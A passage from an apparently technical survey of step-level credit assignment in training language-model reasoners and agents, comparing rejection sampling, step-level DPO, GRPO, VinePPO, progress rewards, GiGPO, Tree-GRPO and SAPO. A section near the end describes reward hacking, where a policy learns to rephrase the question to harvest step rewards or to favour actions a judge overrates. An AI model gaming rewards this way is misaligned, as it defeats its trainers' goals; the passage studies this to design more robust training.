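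But it can't remove B. The new policy was trained only on solutions with right answers, so it always recovers from B, and both first steps now have a Q-value of 1. Further rounds therefore leave B at 20%. A PRM could filter out solutions that contain B, but the policy would then learn the PRM's errors. A PRM trained on rollouts might accept B for the same reason the final-answer check does.

Rejection sampling also discards every wrong answer, so a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts learns from only one of those fifty answers.

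### How much do wrong answers add?

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, compared imitation with step-level DPO. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the solutions. For rejection sampling, the trained model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept up to four varied, correct solutions per problem.

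Training on these solutions worked as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on the stronger models' by more than a percentage point. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model's own wording is easier for it to learn without memorising.

Training on more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In one example, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet. The solution includes the false step that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but doesn't use it and reaches the right answer. To test this explanation, they inserted more such steps into correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than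 the model that wrote the originals.

Step-level DPO sampled eight wrong answers per problem, used rollouts to estimate the value after each step, and cut each answer after the first step with the lowest value. It performed as well as imitation trained on eight times as many problems, while DPO on ordinary pairs of right and wrong answers did not improve on the starting model.

The eightfold figure sounds larger than the gain in accuracy, because imitation improves slowly with more data. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate falls roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. These curves imply the following relative reductions in error:

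| Method | Equivalent increase in problems | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 2× | 10% | 3% |
| Step-level DPO | 8× | 27% | 10% |

If a model got 60% of MATH problems wrong, step-level DPO would reduce that to about 54%. The comparison also counts only problems and leaves out the computation for the many rollouts that step-level DPO needs.

### Are these really step-level pairs?

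Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on sibling steps, labelled according to their advantages, has the same optimal policy as a weighted form of imitation that maximises

$$\sum_i e^{A(s_i,a_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

On the coat tree with $\beta = 1$, A has a weight of 1.22 and B a weight of 0.74. Multiplying all the weights at one prefix by the same number doesn't change the best policy there, so this objective works even with an unknown constant for each prefix. But every weight is positive, so if the data contain only one step after a prefix, training makes that step more likely, however bad it is.

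The algorithm printed for the main experiments doesn't use siblings. It pairs a complete correct solution with a wrong one cut off after its worst step. Both start from the question, and the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel as they do for whole answers. This leaves a true difference of $1 - V^*(s_c)$, where $s_c$ is the prefix at the cut. The difference is close to 1 if the model is unlikely to recover from there, so the comparison is reasonable. However, like DPO on whole answers, training on these pairs can lower the probability of good steps before the cut. The eightfold gain therefore supports removing the text after a serious mistake, but is weaker evidence for the theorem about siblings.

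A smaller experiment did use siblings. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the hard part is choosing the first node after the centre. Step-level DPO greatly reduced test errors when it started from a model briefly trained by imitation, but it was no better than imitation when it started from a model that had memorised the training graphs. The second model's rollouts nearly always succeeded on those graphs, so they no longer showed where it needed to improve.

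### A baseline instead of a sibling

Reinforcement learning can use failures without pairing them. The policy writes an answer, and the algorithm changes the probability of each step in proportion to the result minus a baseline $b(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$R$ is the final reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Rejection sampling from the current policy has the same form at its first update, with a baseline of zero and a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

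The baseline has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of the possible next steps always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

Subtracting a baseline does reduce noise. In the earlier example of an easy prefix, E1 has a reward of 5 and E2 a reward of 4, and the policy writes each half the time. Without a baseline, the update to the policy's preference for E1 is +2.5 after sampling E1 and −2 after sampling E2, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 4.5, the prefix's value, the update is 0.25 whichever one the policy samples. Sampling E2 then makes it less likely, even without a sibling for comparison.

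In DPO, the constant has to cancel within every pair because it is inside a logistic function. Here it cancels only on average, and only if the samples come from the current policy, which a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee.

The commonest algorithm for training agents, according to Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one question and gives every token of answer $i$ the advantage

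$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

It also limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. If five of eight answers to the coat problem are right, every step of a right answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and every step of a wrong one gets −1.29. Training on a right answer that begins with B therefore increases the probability of B.

GRPO still credits steps correctly when averaged over many answers. The table compares each step's advantage with the average result minus 0.6, the question's value, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

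| Step | Advantage | Average result minus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B (wrong) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| A1 (right, after A) | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| A2 (wrong, after A) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| B1 (recovers, after B) | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| B2 (wrong, after B) | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The scores for both steps after A are 0.2 too high, and those for both steps after B are 0.3 too low. Because the error is the same for both steps after a given prefix, it doesn't change the average update. The policy can therefore learn which steps help from outcome rewards alone, and a separate baseline for each prefix mainly reduces noise in the updates.

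### Estimating the baseline with rollouts

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the value of each prefix. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such a network against success rates from 256 rollouts. Given five possible next steps from the same prefix, the network picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training, even though it looked well trained by the usual measure.

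The method replaces the value network with nine rollouts from the start of each step and uses the change in success rate as the step's advantage. These estimates are noisy but unbiased.

The VinePPO paper reports experiments with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MATH. In every case, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO, repeated rejection sampling and a version of DPO applied to whole answers. Rejection sampling overfitted to its training problems towards the end. VinePPO's rollouts made each training step up to five times slower for the smaller model and twice as slow for the larger one, but it still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one.

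PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the difference between their results is good evidence that better step-level credit helps. It doesn't show that VinePPO is better than step-level pairs, because the DPO version didn't use such pairs.

### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (*Rewarding Progress*, 2024) add a step reward to the outcome reward. The step reward is how much a step changes the chance that a different policy, the prover, finishes the solution correctly. They train a model to predict this change, so reinforcement learning doesn't need new rollouts at every step.

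They argue that using the policy's own advantages as the extra reward would add nothing. The algorithm already estimates those advantages, so adding them again only makes the same average update larger. VinePPO doesn't contradict this, because it replaces a noisy estimate of the advantage with a better one.

A useful prover has to succeed after good steps and fail after bad ones. A very strong prover recovers from almost any mistake, while a very weak one fails whatever the step. One option is to use the original policy as the prover, give it several attempts, and count the result as a success if any attempt succeeds. Suppose two steps on a hard problem have success rates of 5% and 1%. With four attempts, these rates rise to 18.5% and 3.9%, and the gap grows from 4 points to about 15. On the coat tree, four attempts would narrow the gap between A and B from 50 points to 24, because the policy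 would usually recover from B.

After Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters were trained by rejection sampling on MATH, reinforcement learning with progress rewards improved their accuracy by 11% and 15%, respectively. Final accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone (more than 6% according to the paper's abstract), and training with progress rewards reached the same accuracy five to six times faster. The two-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, so the benefit doesn't depend on having a stronger model to learn from.

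### Comparing actions taken on the same page

Agents sometimes return to a state that they have already visited. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to estimate a baseline without extra rollouts. Their method, GiGPO, collects every action that the agent took in the same state during a group of attempts. It compares each action's discounted future reward with the group's average, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage:

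$$A(a_t)=A^{\text{attempt}}+\omega\,A^{\text{step}}(a_t)$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step-level comparison.

In one example, an agent on a shopping site clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and fails. Discounting ranks the right click above the wrong one, and both above "next page". But the gap between the right and wrong clicks can be small. If each action discounts the reward by 5% and the purchase follows one action after the right click, the return is 0.95 for the right click, 0.86 for the wrong click and 0 for "next page". The wrong click still gets a clearly positive advantage because the attempt later succeeded.

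*TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO's groups as steps with the same observation. As with the web-page groups in *What Broke & Why*, the steps' histories may differ, which in DPO would leave a constant that doesn't cancel. This matters less when the group average is used as a baseline, because a baseline doesn't have to equal the prefix's exact value. The average is still imperfect because it includes the action's own return and may include returns from later visits that the action caused.

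With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12% on household tasks and 9% on online shopping, and took almost no extra time. It offers little for written mathematics, because nearly every group would contain only one action, with an advantage of zero, and the method would reduce to GRPO.

### Tree-GRPO and its link to step-level DPO

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately create shared prefixes. Their method, Tree-GRPO, starts several separate attempts at a question, then generates new continuations from randomly chosen steps in each. Two starting attempts with two new branches each give six complete attempts, but require only about as much text generation and searching as four separate attempts because the branches reuse earlier text and searches.

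The method scores each attempt twice, against the others in its tree and against all the attempts at the question, and gives every step of the attempt the sum of the two scores. Step-level credit arises because attempts share steps. Suppose a tree contains three attempts that all start with step A, two continuing with A1 and one with A2. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the two A1 attempts each score +1/3 within the tree and the A2 attempt scores −2/3. A appears in all three, so its updates from these scores cancel if the attempts have equal length, as a shared opening cancels in DPO. A can then get credit only from the comparison with other trees.

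Ji and colleagues prove that the within-tree comparison has the same form of gradient as step-level DPO. They assume that each prefix has exactly two possible continuations, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. Both gradients are then

$$w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p-\nabla_\theta\log(1-p)\big]$$

and differ only in the weight $w$. For reinforcement learning, $w = p(1-p)$. The DPO gradient that they print leaves out the reference model, but restoring it would change only the weight.

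The result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because with two continuations the policy has only one number to adjust at that prefix. Every loss that depends on $p$ therefore has a gradient of this form, including the loss for imitating the right continuation, where the weight is $1-p$. Step-level DPO has the same weight if $\beta = 1$ and there is no reference model.

With many possible continuations, reinforcement learning and DPO weight pairs differently. For rewards of 0 and 1, reinforcement learning still amounts to comparing random right and wrong continuations, but it weights every pair equally. DPO weights each pair separately, giving it more weight when the policy ranks the two continuations in the wrong order.

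The weights matter most when successes are rare. At $p = 0.02$, the weight is about 0.02 for reinforcement learning and 0.98 for DPO with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. DPO can learn quickly from a success that someone has already found, while reinforcement learning can't learn from a success until the policy samples one.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions that each take several facts to answer.

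| Model | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 41.8 | 45.3 |

Some of the gain comes simply from having more attempts for the same cost. Tests with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separate the two effects, at budgets equivalent to four and eight separate attempts per question:

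| Sampling | Comparison | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | All attempts | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| Trees | All attempts | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Trees | Within each tree | Training collapsed | 34.6 |
| Trees | Both | 36.8 | 36.4 |

At the smaller budget, sampling from trees added 2 points and comparing attempts within each tree added another 3. More than half of those 3 points came from the small Bamboogle set. Training with within-tree comparison alone collapsed when each tree had only three attempts, probably because three results give too noisy a baseline. The theoretical link to DPO therefore doesn't make within-tree comparison sufficient for training.

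### Step advantages without a tree

Branching takes a lot of computation when an agent needs dozens of searches. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, instead build a graph for each training question that links the relevant people, places and things to the answer. An agent's step earns $2^{-d}$ for each item that it newly finds or cites, where $d$ is the number of links between that item and the answer. Their algorithm, SAPO, subtracts the average step reward of the same attempt, divides by the standard deviation, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. It then uses this number $g_t$ to adjust the attempt's GRPO advantage $A$:

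$$A_t=A+\lambda\,|A|\,g_t$$

This baseline is set per attempt rather than per prefix, which puts early steps at a disadvantage. Suppose a successful search finds items three, two, one and zero links from the answer, in that order. The rewards are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the values of $g_t$ are −1, −0.65, 0.09 and 1. The first step gets the least credit, although the later steps depended on it. If $\lambda$ is below 1, every step of a successful attempt still gets a positive advantage.

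SAPO did better than GRPO on four search benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts, it also beat a method that samples branches. Its step rewards are a rough guide to progress, since their correlation with correct final answers was only 0.33.

Wu and colleagues use the model as its own teacher by adding short pieces of evidence and the agent's wrong answer to its prompt. For each step of a failed attempt, the method compares the teacher's probability for that step with the agent's. If the teacher's is twice as high, the penalty on the step halves. If it is lower, the penalty grows, up to a limit. This is a gradual version of masking the good steps of a wrong answer, and it leaves successful attempts unchanged.

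Copying the teacher directly doesn't work, because a model that already has the evidence stops searching. On 50 training questions, giving the model the evidence raised its accuracy from 46% to 82% but cut the average number of turns from 17.7 to 3.5. When Wu and colleagues used the teacher only to adjust penalties, 100 training steps matched or surpassed 200 steps of GRPO, with about 5% more computation per step. This method could still penalise useful searches too heavily if they look for facts the teacher already has.

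*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge the actions of agents that operate desktop software. The model divides an attempt into subgoals, because the purpose of a click may become clear only several actions later. It then scores each action and each subgoal and combines the two scores. On a benchmark of clearly good and bad actions, it judged 81.2% correctly, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5 with a standard prompt. Adding the scores to GRPO improved the agents' success rate.

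### Gaming the step rewards

When Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues used a strong prover's Q-values as step rewards, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, a form of reward hacking. The prover could still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so this useless step had a high Q-value, although its advantage would have been about zero. This is a practical example of the padding problem in Jia and colleagues' theory.

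Using advantages removes that incentive, but the model that estimates them can still make errors. Shang and colleagues' judge is wrong about nearly one action in five, and a policy may learn to produce the actions the judge overrates. The damage from such errors depends on how the step score enters the update. Wu and colleagues' weights can't turn a penalty into a reward, and neither can SAPO's step scores if $\lambda$ is below 1. GiGPO and the method of Shang and colleagues add a separate step term, which can reward a good action in a failed attempt but can also reward a bad one.

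Most training still uses outcome rewards alone. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the cost of PRMs and the difficulty of extending them to new tasks, and DeepSeek gave similar reasons for dropping them from R1. The GRPO results help explain why outcome rewards alone can work, since these rewards credit steps correctly on average if the policy generates enough answers.

### When fixed pairs still make sense

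Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every new answer. If the only labels are people's comparisons of a fixed set of steps, DPO can train on them directly, whereas reinforcement learning would first need a reward model, which the policy could then exploit. Fixed pairs also suit agents whose actions are slow, expensive or hard to undo, because training requires no new attempts.

Step-level pairs can also help when successes are rare. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no right one 85% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO. Someone who finds one good continuation, perhaps by starting from a later prefix, can put it in a pair and train on it repeatedly. The pair will become outdated as the policy changes, so this works best for raising the success rate until reinforcement learning can be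 used instead.

Pairs are also useful when the working has to be sound. Rejection sampling and outcome rewards don't train the policy to avoid the mistake B once it always recovers from it, but a pair labelled for correctness can prefer A to B even when both lead to 33. The loss then no longer maximises the number of right answers, which is intentional because the goal is sound working.
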